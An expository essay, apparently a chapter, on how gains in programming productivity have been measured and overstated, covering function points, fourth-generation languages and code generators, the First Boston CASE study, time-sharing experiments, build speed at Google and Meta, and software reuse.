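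The counter then scores the whole program from 0 to 5 on each of 14 characteristics, such as its transaction rate and how easy it is to install. The counter multiplies the total by 0.01 and adds 0.65 to get an adjustment factor. If the scores add up to 25, the factor is 0.90 and the program has 28 × 0.90 = 25.2 function points. The lowest and highest possible scores would give 18.2 and 37.8, so the adjustment alone can double the result.

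The club's program has 25.2 function points whether it is written in assembly language or COBOL. If the COBOL version takes half the hours, measured productivity doubles, as it should. Spooner liked function points because they are tied to the user's needs and programmers cannot easily inflate them. He also saw that people might disagree over whether an item was an input or an inquiry, and that managers might rely on the measure too much.

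Function points are a poor measure of software whose difficulty is internal. "Complex processing" is only one of the 14 characteristics, so the hardest mathematics can raise the factor by at most 0.05, or 1.4 points for the club's program. A compiler with few inputs and outputs would score low however clever its optimisation. The rework of the Multics drum program would score close to nothing, because it changed little that a user could see. *An Empirical Test of Object-Based Output Measurement Metrics* argued that output measures also needed re-examining for tools that build programs from ready-made parts, and tested a new measure that counts those parts.

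By 1983 IBM had counted 191 projects at 17 sites, totaling 137,000 function points, 9 million lines of code and 830 work-years, or about 165 function points and 10,800 lines per work-year. Albrecht's totals do not separate the languages, so they can't be used to compare productivity between them. They are evidence against a single constant rate for all programming, since IBM's developers produced about nine times as many lines a year as Corbató's. Some of the gap may come from reused code, because the guideline lets a project claim the function points of existing software that it installs.

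Later data collections do report languages separately. *An Empirical Study on the Factors Affecting Software Development Productivity* (Lavazza, Morasca and Tosi, 2018) analysed 989 new projects from the International Software Benchmarking Standards Group, which collects data that software developers submit voluntarily. The median project produced 0.425 function points per hour in Microsoft Access, 0.103 in Java, 0.063 in COBOL and 0.044 in C#. The difference between COBOL and C# was statistically significant.

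Although these figures measure output in the same unit, the differences between languages more likely reflect the jobs people use them for than how fast people can program in them. Taken at face value, the figures would mean that programmers work almost ten times as fast in Access as in C#, and that moving from COBOL (1960) to C# (2000) slows them down. Lavazza and colleagues suggest that Access projects are simpler, though they had no evidence on the reasons for the difference. Their results also differed in places from Jones's figures and from a study of open-source projects by Delorey and colleagues.

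### Converting lines into function points

Counting function points takes trained people, so many organisations count lines of code instead and convert them to function points with a table, a practice called backfiring. According to Jones, one function point corresponds to about 106.7 COBOL statements, and as many as 100,000 projects may have used such ratios. He considers them very inaccurate, because the true ratio varies more than fivefold between languages and companies, and vendors' tables disagree.

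Suppose two programmers write the same 100-function-point program in COBOL, one in 6,000 statements and the other in 12,000. Backfiring, which converts statement counts to function points, gives 56 function points for the first version and 112 for the second. If both took the same time, the programmer who wrote more statements appears twice as productive, so backfiring has the same main fault as counting lines.

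Converting statement counts to function points with a table of ratios is even more misleading for comparing languages, because the reasoning can be circular. Taliaffero reported that programmers write 2,400 statements a year in every language. At the table's ratio of 106.7 statements per function point, a COBOL programmer delivers 22 function points a year. In a language with a third of that ratio, a programmer delivers 67. Productivity appears to have tripled, but the factor of three came from the table, not from observing programmers finish work sooner.

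### Timing people on the same task

Experiments avoid the problem of units by timing programmers on the same task. Researchers have used them to compare languages and, later, AI tools. The main difficulty is that programmers differ so much. Corbató mentioned research by Sackman, Erikson and Grant that found ten-to-one differences in ability among programmers with similar experience.

A small study can make one language look faster than another by luck. Six programmers might need 10, 20, 30, 40, 60 and 100 hours for a task in either of two languages. If the 10-, 30- and 40-hour programmers happen to get the first language, they average 27 hours and the others average 60, so the first language looks more than twice as fast. Assigning people at random prevents deliberate bias, but only a larger group makes such accidents unlikely. Having each person use both languages also helps, though a second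 attempt at the same task goes faster in any language.

Volunteers cause a different bias, which tends to make a new tool look good. People who sign up to try a tool probably expect to like it, and companies that send their figures to a database probably have figures they are happy to share. Learning time has the opposite effect. Good programmers on their first try with the Multics PL/I compiler produced code 5 to 10 times worse than handwritten code, while the best tuned programs were 2 to 3 times worse, so an early trial would have made PL/I look worse than it turned out to be.

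Experiments also have to be short, and short tasks leave out most of the work in a large project. In a study by Sackman's group, one programmer needed about 178 hours to code and debug a program of 3,200 words. Brooks scaled this up to a yearly rate of 35,800 statements, more than ten times what the OS/360 teams achieved. The difference comes from planning, documentation, integration with other people's programs and much of the testing. In Brooks's experience, coding is only about a sixth of the job.

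### Comparing before with after

Real projects include what an experiment leaves out, but no two are the same. General Motors' comparison of FORTRAN with assembly-language programs drew on real projects, as do most of the figures companies report when they adopt a tool.

The mix of projects can change at the same time as the tool. At Bell's rates, a department that splits its time evenly between control programs and translators averages 1,400 words per man-year. If it later spends 80 per cent of its time on translators, the average rises to 1,880, a gain of 34 per cent without any new tool. This bias usually favours a new tool, because a cautious manager tries it on easy jobs first.

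Differences in project size can also distort productivity comparisons. Brooks cited studies in which effort grew as the number of instructions to the power of 1.5. If that is right, a pilot project half the size of the old one needs only 35 per cent of the effort, and so appears to produce 1.4 times as many instructions for the same effort. A team that rewrites an existing program has a similar advantage, since it has already solved the problem once. People may also work harder for a while because somebody is measuring them, which Spooner discusses as the Hawthorne effect.

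### Asking developers

The easiest way to measure a tool's effect on programming speed is to ask people how much time it saved them. They have to guess how long the job would have taken without it, and programmers guess badly even about work they are planning in detail. Charles Portman, a software manager at the British computer maker ICL, found that his teams' jobs took about twice as long as they had carefully estimated. He had them keep daily logs, which showed that they spent only half of the working week on programming and debugging. The rest went to machine breakdowns, meetings, paperwork, sickness and unrelated jobs, and this lost time accounted for the entire error.

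The same oversight inflates reported speed-ups. If a tool doubled the programming speed of a developer on one of Portman's teams, the developer could truthfully report the doubling but would get through only 1.33 times as much work in a week, because the other tasks, which took up half the week, would go no faster.

Guesses about how much work the old method would have taken can also be too low, which understates the tool's benefit. Jones compared 50 manual estimates with the results and found them 34 per cent too optimistic about cost on average, although he sells software that competes with manual estimates. If the programmer who guessed three days for hand-coding his FORTRAN job was equally optimistic, FORTRAN saved him more than he thought. The error also varies with the size of the task. The Shape of Code compared developers' forecasts of lines added or changed with the actual numbers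 for 2,692 tasks, and found that developers guessed too low on small tasks and too high on large ones, with a wide scatter.

The table gives the direction in which each measure most often misstates the gain from a new language or tool.

| Measure | Typical error in the gain |
|---|---|
| Lines per day | Too low, because the better language needs fewer lines |
| Statement counts with the constant-lines rule | Too high, unless design and testing shrink with the code |
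| Function points per hour, many companies' projects | Either way, depending on who uses the tool for what |
| Function points converted from lines | Towards whatever the conversion table assumes |
| Short experiments | Too high for a whole project, but too low if people are still learning |
| Before-and-after comparisons | Usually too high, because easier jobs tend to move first |
| Developers' own estimates | Usually too high for the working week, because people think of coding time |

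## Did later languages and code generators repeat the gain?

By the early 1970s, many business programmers had stopped using assembly language. EDP Analyzer's *Progress Toward Easier Programming* (1975) cites a survey of 164 companies that scored each language by how many companies used it and for how much of their programming. COBOL scored 59, assembly language 20 and report generators 6. Most potential buyers of a new tool already had a compiler that managed storage cells and index registers, so the new tool had to save work on something else.

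Sellers of fourth-generation languages promised another large gain in productivity. INPUT's *Fourth Generation Languages Update* (1985) remarked that the claims would sound all too familiar to anyone who knew the history of programming languages. FORTRAN had probably cut the cost of producing a working program by a factor of two to four. For its successors, the more believable figures for ordinary business programs range from no gain to a doubling of productivity. The larger figures come from jobs that closely fitted the tool or from measures that overstate its benefit.

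### Tools that start from the result

A COBOL program spells out how to process data. To report total salaries by department, the programmer describes the employee file, opens it, reads the records one at a time, adds each salary to the right total, prints the totals and closes the file. Information Builders' *FOCUS Language*, the documentation of a competing product, uses a similar report to explain the alternative, which is to state what the report should contain and leave the steps to the software. In FOCUS, the heart of the request is

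SUM SALARY BY DEPARTMENT

with one line before it to name the file and one after it to end the request. The trade called such products fourth-generation languages, counting machine code, assembly language and languages like COBOL as the first three generations. The label covered very different things. Schussel (1988), in *A Perspective on the Application of Fourth Generation Languages*, sorted the products into five categories. Some could only retrieve information from existing databases, while others were full programming languages meant to replace COBOL.

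Many of the early products were code generators. With WORK TEN, a 1970s generator, the programmer filled in four kinds of form, and the software wrote a COBOL program from them. The generator supplied the routine parts of a business program, such as reading the day's transactions, matching each one to its customer or stock record, and keeping running totals. The programmer still wrote the calculations specific to the job, in a notation close to COBOL.

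Computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools start from diagrams. An analyst might draw one box for customers, another for accounts, and a line showing that a customer can hold several accounts. The tool stores the diagram and can generate the database definitions from it. Banker and Kauffman (1991), in *Reuse and Productivity in Integrated Computer-Aided Software Engineering*, distinguish tools for analysis and design from tools for coding and testing, and call a tool "integrated" if it supports both.

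Model-driven engineering, which became popular in the 2000s, takes the idea further by treating the model as the program. To change the software, practitioners change the model and regenerate the code, and they try not to edit the generated code.

### What users of the early generators reported

The newsletter EDP Analyzer asked several companies in 1975 how their generators compared with COBOL. National Steel and Shipbuilding, which had used WORK TEN for nearly all its batch programs since 1971, said developing and debugging a program took 60 to 65 per cent as long as in COBOL. That makes the work 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast.

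In 1969 the shipping company Matson Navigation needed a freight system that it expected to take well over 50 man-years in COBOL. It estimated about 32 man-years in Adpac, a generator that produced machine code directly, and chose Adpac. These estimates implied a gain of about 1.6 times. The company later reported a larger gain, with Adpac programs needing a half to a third as many punched cards as COBOL programs and the time for design, coding, testing and documentation falling in the same proportion.

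Matson based the later figure on rewriting many of its own programs in Adpac, and a program is faster to write the second time, whatever the language. The earlier figure relies on an estimate that the freight system would have taken 50 man-years in COBOL, which nobody tested by writing it in COBOL. But the earlier figure covers a whole new system, and it agrees with the shipbuilder's experience.

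Combustion Engineering, a maker of steam generators, estimated that ASI-ST, a data management system with its own fill-in forms, needed at most a tenth as many lines of code as COBOL. That matched the tenfold gain sellers liked to advertise, but the company reported a smaller gain in working time. Jobs that used to take man-months took man-weeks, which suggests a factor of about four.

Competing bids provide evidence that relies less on guesswork. The University of California twice asked outside firms to bid on programming work after somebody else had written the specifications. Both times, the lowest bidder used a set of generators called GENASYS and bid about half as much as the next-lowest bidder. The firm delivered the first system on schedule at a fixed price, so it could do what it had promised. But the price difference may overstate the savings in effort, because a firm selling a new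 service may accept a thin margin.

The newsletter would have included only companies that kept their tools, so its figures are more likely to be too high than too low. Even so, apart from Combustion Engineering's, the reported gains cluster around one and a half to two times, with Matson's claim of two to three times at the upper end.

### A shorter program that took longer

In *Third-generation versus fourth-generation software development*, Misra and Jalics (1988) compared tools on the same task, which the companies had not done. They built one application in COBOL and in two fourth-generation tools for personal computers, dBase III and PC/Focus. Both newer tools needed less code. The dBase III version took less time to develop than the COBOL version, but the PC/Focus version took more. The COBOL program performed clearly better than either.

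The PC/Focus result contradicts the constant-lines rule, under which programmers should have finished the shorter program sooner. A compact language can reduce the number of lines while making each one harder to work out, particularly when the language doesn't handle the job easily.

In Sheidler (1988), *Comments, with reply on 'Third-generation versus fourth-generation software development'*, an employee of Information Builders, the maker of PC/Focus, objected and wrote the part of the application that Misra and Jalics had found awkward in 31 lines. This is good evidence that an expert would have written the program differently, but weaker evidence about development time, because Misra and Jalics had already found that PC/Focus programs were short, and the dispute was partly over how long it takes to find the short version. Mresse (1988), of the University of Zurich, questioned the whole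 experimental set-up in *Comments, with reply, on 'Third-generation versus fourth-generation software development'*. Misra and Jalics replied that they had never suggested fourth-generation languages were unnecessary.

The comparison used only one application, so it cannot establish how fast each language is in general. It does show that the label "fourth-generation" predicts little by itself, since one product with that label was faster than COBOL and another was slower.

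### First Boston's eightfold rise

The most detailed record of a CASE tool comes from First Boston, a New York investment bank. In late 1986 the bank committed $65 million to a new method of developing software and a new set of trading applications. Its staff tested the CASE tools on the market, found none that suited them, and built their own, called High Productivity Systems (HPS). Developers drew diagrams, laid out screens and wrote instructions in a single "rules language". Generators turned the instructions into COBOL, C and other languages for the bank's three kinds of computer. HPS also kept every rule, screen and report in a central store so that other projects could reuse them.

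Banker and Kauffman (1992), in *Measuring the Development Performance of Integrated Computer Aided Software Engineering*, first observed three small pilot projects, in which developers delivered 149, 175 and 272 function points per person-month. Estimates for business software at the time were around eight. The researchers had reduced the pilot figures by about 40 per cent to reach these numbers, because the pilots skipped the early analysis that an ordinary project includes.

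The pilots had other advantages. The researchers and the bank's staff wrote the specifications and designed the second pilot around features that HPS supported well. The team with the highest score had already built the same system in an older language at another firm.

The first pilot also shows how uncertain the comparison with traditional methods was. One developer built a sales-tracking system for retailers in six weeks. First Boston's project managers thought a reduced version would have taken about ten weeks by traditional methods, which makes HPS 1.7 times as fast. When asked in a different way, they estimated at least four months for a minimal version and two years for the full one. An outside consulting firm estimated at least two years even for a minimal version, or eight months with commercial fourth-generation tools. Depending on the estimate, HPS was between 1.7 and 17 times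 as fast.

Banker and Kauffman then examined 20 full-scale projects from the first two years of HPS, using the bank's records of working time and their own counts of function points. They separated online applications, which respond to a user immediately, from batch applications, which process many records in one run.

| Function points per person-month | First year | Second year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
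| Online applications | 32.1 | 135.4 | 4.2 |
| Batch applications | 9.4 | 38.4 | 4.1 |
| All applications | 15.6 | 121.6 | 7.8 |

The combined figure rose almost eightfold, although productivity on neither kind of application rose by much more than fourfold. The difference arose because developers spent less of their time on batch applications, on which they delivered far fewer function points per month in both years. Batch work fell from 73 per cent of working time in the first year to 14 per cent in the second. If the developers had divided their time as in the first year but worked at the second year's rates, they would have averaged about 65 function points per person-month, or 4.2 times the first year's figure. The second-year batch rate also comes from a single project.

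Banker and Kauffman had to rely on an estimate of productivity before HPS because First Boston had not measured it before 1987. Consulting firms estimated that large financial institutions produced eight to ten function points per person-month, and managers who had worked at such institutions thought the figure applied to First Boston too. On that basis, productivity in the first year was 1.6 to 2 times the old level, although it had not improved for batch applications.

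Seven managers who had run HPS projects also estimated a gain when the researchers asked them to compare. On average, they thought traditional development would have taken 115 per cent longer, a gain of about 2.2 times, though their answers varied widely. Banker and Kauffman concluded from the second-year figures that the managers had underestimated the gain. That may be right, but the managers may also have been thinking of similar jobs done in two ways, while the averages compare different jobs.

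The rise from the first year to the second came more from reuse than from code generation, since developers had code generators in both years. They built 55 per cent of each application's parts from scratch in the first year and 25 per cent in the second. In Banker and Kauffman's statistical model, halving the share built from scratch was associated with 3.8 times as many function points for the same labour. Function points count reused parts in full, so the rise is a poor measure of how fast developers wrote new code.

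The choice of projects probably raised the averages somewhat. Banker and Kauffman excluded one very unproductive project as an outlier because its requirements had changed and its schedule had been interrupted. Both problems are common in software work, so if a tool works well only without them, it saves less than its average suggests.

The averages also leave out the cost of building HPS. At the estimated old rate of eight function points a month, the 20 applications would have taken about 285 person-years. That labour would have cost 65 million dollars only if each person-year cost about 228,000 dollars, well above a programmer's salary in the 1980s. The comparison is rough, because the 65 million also paid for work outside the 20 projects, and the bank went on using the tool. Still, it suggests that a bank that needed only these applications would have spent less by writing them the old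 way.

### What large collections of projects show

One bank with its own tool may not be typical. *Trends in Systems Development Among PEP Members* (Woodward, 1989) analysed 344 projects submitted by clients of the consultancy Butler Cox, about 85 per cent of them British. Woodward rated each project on a productivity index calculated from its size in statements, its effort and its duration. Near the average, one point on the index corresponds to a difference of about 30 per cent in effort.

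Some projects in fourth-generation languages scored high on this index, especially those that used screen painters, which let a developer lay out a screen by drawing it. They also delivered many function points per man-month. The high index scores are the more striking result, because an index based on statements is biased against a language that needs few of them.

Projects that used modern structured methods and tools did worse, often with below-average productivity and above-average error rates. Woodward warned that he could not always separate cause from effect, and here the causation could easily run the other way, because managers have more reason to bring in a new method when a project is difficult. He also suspected misuse, and advised clients to train people properly and match the tool to the job.

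Lavazza and colleagues used the database of the International Software Benchmarking Standards Group to compare 497 projects whose teams reported using CASE tools with 851 whose teams reported using none. They found no significant difference in productivity, either for new systems or for changes to existing ones. The database counts any software that supports development as CASE, from a diagram editor to a full generator, so the result does not rule out large gains from a particular tool. But it makes it unlikely that using a CASE tool typically doubled a team's output.

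Their figures by language suggest modest differences among general-purpose languages. For new systems, Java's median productivity was 1.6 times COBOL's and nearly equal to C's. For changes to existing systems, COBOL, Java, C and Visual Basic were statistically indistinguishable. The exception was NATURAL, a fourth-generation language for business databases, whose median was the highest in the comparison at 1.7 times COBOL's.

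These ratios again reflect the jobs as well as the languages. The figures for changes are also imprecise, because the database records the size of the part of the program that was changed, not the size of the change, so adding a field can count the same as rewriting a calculation. But if moving from C or COBOL to a newer general-purpose language had brought anything like FORTRAN's gain, some sign of it should appear in the data from 1,570 maintenance projects.

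A US defence study reached a similarly modest result when it compared two languages of the same generation. The military required its contractors to use Ada, and some wanted permission to use C++. *Ada and C++* brought together several analyses, including one of cost and productivity records from existing projects and another that applied a standard cost model to both languages. None of them found a compelling reason to waive the requirement. A large saving from C++ would have been such a reason, so the result suggests there wasn't one, though it doesn't prove the languages were equal, because the study only asked whether C++ justified an exception.

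### Why the gain depended on the job

Published estimates of the productivity gain from CASE tools ranged from nothing to about a hundredfold. Banker and Kauffman collected several, including IBM's claim of 20 to 30 per cent for its own product, Sony's claim of 600 per cent in a limited range of applications, and estimates in the popular press of up to about 10,000 per cent. Other users reported little or no gain. Few firms could have checked such claims against their own results. *An Empirical Test of Object-Based Output Measurement Metrics* cites a survey in which only 13 per cent of 196 firms that used CASE tools had any programme for measuring productivity.

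Some of the spread is exaggeration, but some of it reflects how much of each job a tool could cover. A generator has ready-made solutions only for the problems its designers expected. *Output Measurement Metrics in an Object-Oriented Computer Aided Software Engineering (CASE) Environment* (Banker, Kauffman and Kumar, 1990) describes this limit in a tool used at a large New York investment bank. The tool's high-level rules could generally express the most common functions in the bank's business, but for complex or unusual functions, developers used modules written in an older language.

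The makers of GENASYS acknowledged the same limit. They believed their standard designs met 80 to 90 per cent of the needs of any business application, and they programmed the rest by hand. Suppose a generator makes the standard parts ten times cheaper. A job consisting only of standard reports then becomes ten times cheaper, and the seller's claim is true. If 15 per cent of an application's features are unusual but cost no more each than the rest, the overall gain is 1 / (0.15 + 0.085), or about 4.3. But features are often unusual because they are difficult. If that 15 per cent accounts for half the original cost, the gain is only 1.8.

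The step from compilers to code generators brought a smaller gain than the step from assembly language to FORTRAN, because each new generator applied to a narrower set of programs than FORTRAN had. Every program for the IBM 704 had to keep track of storage cells and registers, so a compiler could help with nearly all of them. A generator that handled file matching and report layout could help with much of a payroll system, but with almost none of a compiler or a reactor simulation.

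Generators also left people to decide what to build. The University of California had to renegotiate its second GENASYS contract because another contractor's specifications were incomplete, and finishing them took extra time and money. INPUT's *Software Productivity* (1986) blamed misdirected effort for the industry's disappointing results. Companies had more and better tools than five years earlier, but the tools dealt with code, languages and databases instead of whole systems, and INPUT's analysts seriously doubted that performance had improved.

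### What learning and maintenance took back

Experienced COBOL programmers were productive in WORK TEN after two weeks. Matson thought a fair trial of Adpac needed two to three months because people took that long to learn to think in it. First Boston's managers said that developers became productive in HPS after two months and showed no noticeable improvement after about six.

These delays matter most in short trials. If a programmer produces nothing for two months while learning a tool and then works 1.6 times as fast as before, they make up the lost output in a little over three more months. Time spent learning can make a good tool look bad in its first project, but it can't explain a small gain over several years unless staff or tools change often.

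Programmers' reluctance to use generators may have been a bigger obstacle than learning how to use them. Some users told EDP Analyzer that their programmers resisted generators with fill-in forms, perhaps because filling in forms seemed to downgrade their skills. At Combustion Engineering, analysts and programmers were more willing to use a version of ASI-ST that let them type free-form statements, even though the software translated those statements into the same forms.

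Whether a generator made maintenance easier could depend on whether the buyer received the generator and specifications along with the code. The Arizona Bank bought a generated application but received only the COBOL output. Its programmers found the code hard to maintain because the generator had chosen the data names and the file-matching logic was difficult to alter. For its next system, the bank insisted on also getting the generator and the original short specifications. Its programmers then made their changes in the specifications and seldom looked at the COBOL. When the bank moved to a new operating system, they converted 51 programs in three man-months by changing one card in each and regenerating the code.

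Model-driven engineering makes the bank's second arrangement a general rule. It saves work only if nobody edits the generated code by hand, since regenerating the code would overwrite the edits. The program's owner also depends on the generator for as long as the program is in use.

Woodward found that his clients made good use of fourth-generation languages for new systems, but maintaining their existing COBOL-era applications offset the improvement. If a department spends 60 per cent of its time on old programs and a new language doubles its speed on the rest, it gets through the same work only 1.25 times as fast. The share of work in fourth-generation languages had not changed significantly over the period he studied, so the old programs were not disappearing quickly. He advised clients to redevelop the old programs in the new languages where they could, which would have taken time away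 from new systems.

The table sets the main results side by side.

| Tool | Setting | Ratio to the older method | Strength of design |
|---|---|---|---|
| WORK TEN | Batch programs at one shipbuilder, against COBOL | 1.5 to 1.7 times faster | Weak: a satisfied user's estimate |
| Adpac | One shipping company, against COBOL | 1.6 in the plan, 2 to 3 after rewriting programs | Weak: one estimate, and one comparison that favours the second attempt |
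| ASI-ST | One engineering company, against COBOL | A tenth of the lines, perhaps a quarter of the time | Weak: estimates, mostly of code size |
| GENASYS | Two university contracts | About half the next lowest bid | Fair: real prices for the same specification, but only two |
| dBase III and PC/Focus | One application, against COBOL | dBase III faster, PC/Focus slower | Fair: same task, but a single disputed case |
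| HPS, first year | 13 projects at one bank, against an estimated baseline | 1.6 to 2 times more function points per month | Fair: recorded hours, but nobody had measured the baseline |
| HPS, second year against first | 20 projects at one bank | 7.8 overall, about 4 with the same mix of work | Fair: recorded hours, but reuse and a better tool arrived together |
| Fourth-generation languages | 344 mostly British projects | Higher productivity in some projects | Fair: many projects, but cause and effect are hard to separate |
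| NATURAL | Changes to existing systems, against COBOL | 1.7 times the median | Fair: 361 projects, but the jobs differ |
| CASE tools of any kind | 1,348 projects from many companies | No significant difference | Fair: large sample, but voluntary data and a loose definition |

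## What did faster feedback and reusable code add?

Code generators reduced the time it took to write programs, but programmers also spent a lot of time waiting to learn whether a program worked. Under batch processing, which was usual in the 1960s, they handed each job to computer room staff, who ran the jobs one after another and returned the printed results, often hours later. A programmer who had mistyped one character found out only then, and had to correct it, resubmit the job and wait again.

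Time-sharing systems, such as MIT's CTSS, removed the queue by connecting everyone's terminals to one computer. At the System Development Corporation, a California firm that did research for the US military, the computer kept users' programs on a magnetic drum. It copied one program at a time into main memory, ran it for a fraction of a second, put it back and moved to the next. It skipped any program whose user was still thinking, so thinking used no machine time. Time-sharing needed more hardware and software than batch processing, and critics predicted that easy access would make programmers lazy and careless.

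### Twelve programmers and a two-hour wait

The firm's own researchers tested this in *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programing Performance* (Sackman, Erikson and Grant, 1966; published in a journal in 1968). Twelve experienced programmers each wrote two programs, one to evaluate algebraic equations and one to find the only path through a 400-cell maze. Each programmer debugged one program online, at a terminal, and the other offline, by giving written instructions to a staff member and waiting two hours for the results. The researchers assigned the programmers at random, with six debugging each program online and six offline. They measured debugging time from when the program compiled without serious errors to when it handled a standard set of inputs correctly.

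In a second experiment, nine trainees solved two easier problems. In the offline version, they ran their own programs but had to quit after every attempt and typically waited minutes for a free terminal.

| Task | Online, average hours | Offline, average hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, experienced programmers | 34.5 | 50.2 | 1.5 |
| Maze, experienced programmers | 4.0 | 12.3 | 3.1 |
| Sorting numbers, trainees | 0.71 | 4.7 | 6.6 |
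| Cube puzzle, trainees | 9.2 | 13.6 | 1.5 |

The hours include the time people spent waiting for results. Offline, the algebra program took 15.7 hours longer, or about eight two-hour waits, and the maze program took 8.3 hours longer, or about four. Programmers who had other work to do during those waits would have lost far less time than the table suggests. *Programmer Variability*, a 1981 letter by Dickey, reanalysed the results for the eight programmers who already knew the experiment's high-level language and found time-sharing 2.53 times as fast, mainly because of the two-hour wait. Lampson's *A Critique of "An Exploratory Investigation of Programmer Performance"* had already complained that the researchers failed to consider what their numbers meant.

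Working online saved the trainees considerably more time than they had spent waiting offline, which suggests that less waiting explains only part of the gain. Sackman and colleagues thought that people who could return to the computer at once did not have to "warm up" and recall the details of the problem.

Time-sharing probably did speed up debugging, but both experiments were too small to measure the gain precisely, so the ratios in the table are rough. Among the experienced programmers, the difference in hours was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for a few very long times and for how fast each person coded. The ratios also apply only to debugging. If debugging takes a third of a project, making it 1.5 to 3 times as fast makes the whole project only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast.

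### The 28-to-1 programmer

The experiment became famous for the 28 to 1 ratio between the slowest programmer, who took 170 hours to debug the algebra program, and the fastest, who took 6. Sackman and colleagues thought that such differences between people overshadowed the difference between online and offline work.

Dickey showed that the ratio partly reflected different working conditions and languages, since the 170-hour programmer had worked offline in machine language and the 6-hour programmer online in a high-level language. After allowing for these differences, Dickey attributed a ratio of only about 5 to 1 to the programmers themselves. Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, found a ratio of at most 14 to 1 among people working under the same conditions, and 9.5 to 1 after also excluding those who had used assembly language.

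Prechelt objected to comparing the best with the worst, because the ratio tends to grow with the number of people tested. He collected the working times of 614 people on 61 tasks from other experiments. A typical member of the slower half took about twice as long as a typical member of the faster half, a difference still as large as the gain from many new tools.

### From seconds to fractions of a second

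By the late 1970s, people at terminals often waited only seconds for the computer to respond. Psychologists had argued that a two-second wait was acceptable because users would spend it thinking about their next step. Doherty and Thadhani (1982) disputed this in a brochure for IBM, which employed them both and sold the larger processors that faster responses often required.

A transaction consisted of a user's command and the computer's reply. When the computer took 3 seconds to reply, a programmer completed about 180 transactions an hour, compared with 371 when it took 0.3 seconds. The shorter wait alone explains little of the rise. At 180 an hour, each transaction took 20 seconds, of which 17 passed between the reply and the user's next command. If users had still taken 17 seconds when replies were faster, they would have completed only 208 transactions an hour, but they took 9.4 seconds.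 According to the brochure, people hold a short sequence of actions in mind and lose track of it when they have to wait for the computer.

More transactions do not necessarily mean more finished work, because a user who gets instant replies may try things out in smaller steps. The brochure's gains for fixed tasks are smaller. When engineers wired a circuit card on screen, cutting the reply time from 0.6 to 0.25 seconds shortened the job by 20 per cent at one IBM laboratory and 35 per cent at another.

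Records from the US National Institutes of Health also support the idea that slow replies delay users by more than the wait itself. As the number of simultaneous users grew from 300 to nearly 400, the average reply slowed to 4 seconds and the average session lengthened from 32 minutes to 48. People still made about 90 transactions per session, so each transaction took almost 11 seconds longer, but the computer's reply accounted for at most 4 of those seconds. Slower batch jobs may explain some of the rest, since each session included two.

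The brochure's software figures come from a single project at IBM's site in Portsmouth, England. Programmers who got responses in 0.84 seconds instead of 2.3 produced 14.4 function points a month, 58 per cent more than the 9.1 on a similar project six months earlier. But each programmer also got their own terminal, and the team may have worked harder because management had set the project up to test the idea.

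### Builds at Google and Meta

Programmers now get instant replies to what they type, but they still have to wait for large programs to build, which involves compiling and assembling the program and often testing it. Meta's *Buck2* (2023) describes a build tool that finished builds twice as fast as its predecessor. Meta said its engineers produced "meaningfully more code" as a result, but gave no figure.

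*Developer Productivity for Humans, Part 4* (Jaspan and Green, 2023) describes an experiment at Google. According to a summary by DX, a company that sells software for measuring developers' productivity, Google selected 15 per cent of its developers and moved them to faster build machines without telling them. The median developer's builds became only a few seconds faster. Nothing changed for two months, but in the third these developers ran one more build a week than the others and submitted 24 more lines of code. They also spent 11 per cent less active time on small and medium-sized changes. The effect lasted through a two-month extension of the experiment.

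A few seconds per build add up to very little, so if the 11 per cent is real, most of it must come from developers staying on task. The researchers found that people returned to work sooner after shorter builds, and they found no build time below which this benefit suddenly appeared. But they tracked seven outcomes and found the time saving only for smaller changes, so chance may have contributed.

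In *What's DAT?*, Beller, Park and colleagues (2025) measured another kind of feedback at Meta, using software that logs how long a developer actively works on each change. For about 20 changes that they also recorded on video, the logged times were on average within about 5 per cent of the true times.

Mocks replace part of a program, such as a database, during a test. When a programmer changed the form of the data that the real database returned, the old mocks broke, and the programmer learned this only after the automated tests had run. Meta built a version of mocks that let the editor flag the error immediately, and converted a random half of the mocks that software could convert. Among roughly 10,000 changes, those to converted files took about 14 per cent less time, a speed-up of 1.16. The comparison group may have included mocks too unusual to convert, which are probably harder to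 work with, so the true gain could be smaller.

Other experiments at Meta found that small improvements to a tool's interface often had no significant effect on authoring time. Some organisations have also given up build tools like Google's Bazel because the tools needed more maintenance, and sped up builds less, than they had expected, according to research cited in *Does Using Bazel Help Speed Up Continuous Integration Builds?* (2024).

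Saving machine time does not always save people's time. *Practitioners' Challenges and Perceptions of CI Build Failure Predictions at Atlassian* (2024) found that failed builds of the main version wasted 120 hours of build time per project per year at the software company. The effect on developers depends on whether anyone was waiting for those builds. The blog jmmv.dev (2021) points out that slow builds break people's concentration when they are waiting for the result, whereas a nightly build can take longer without doing much harm.

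### Why reuse can save more than faster coding

Once the computer replies instantly, faster feedback can't save any more waiting time. Reuse has more room to grow, because each finished component, a piece of software that other programs can call, adds to the stock. Reuse also saves more work than faster coding does. Suppose a component takes 100 hours to produce, including 25 hours of coding. A tool that makes coding ten times faster saves 22.5 hours. Reusing an existing component saves most of the design and testing as well.

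Lim (1994), in *Effects of reuse on quality, productivity, and economics*, reported on two reuse programmes at Hewlett-Packard. Mohagheghi and Conradi (2007), in *Quality, productivity and economic benefits of software reuse*, give his cost figures. Making a component reusable cost 111 per cent as much as writing an ordinary one, because its designers had to understand several products' needs. Fitting it into a product cost 19 per cent. If the cost of an ordinary component is 1, n products that share a reusable one pay

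1.11 + 0.19n

instead of n. Two products pay 1.49 instead of 2, so the component pays for itself at the second use. Ten products pay 3.01 instead of 10, which is 3.3 times cheaper.

In practice, reuse took longer to pay off. One of Hewlett-Packard's programmes recovered its costs in the second year and the other only in the sixth. Products used each component between one and eight times, and a reusable component that only one product uses costs more than an ordinary one. Reuse also covers only part of a product. If reusing components takes 19% of the work of writing new code, and they replace half the code in a job, the whole job goes about 1.7 times as fast, provided somebody else has already paid to create them.

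Mohagheghi and Conradi reviewed eleven industrial studies of reuse from 1994 to 2005, none of them a controlled experiment. Five found significantly fewer defects with reuse, and three found significantly less effort spent on corrections. Both results are plausible, since earlier users have already found some of the faults in reused code.

The evidence on productivity is weaker. Three studies found significantly more code per hour, but they counted reused code as output, as First Boston's function points did. Of the two studies that counted just new code, only one found a significant gain. *An industrial study of reuse, quality, and productivity*, one of the eleven, found no clear relationship between the amount of reuse and productivity. Direct comparisons of effort are more informative. In one study, planned reuse took 42 to 81 per cent less effort than new development for five of seven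 components, and another study found a reduction of about half. Both studies were small, and companies are more likely to publish successes than failures.

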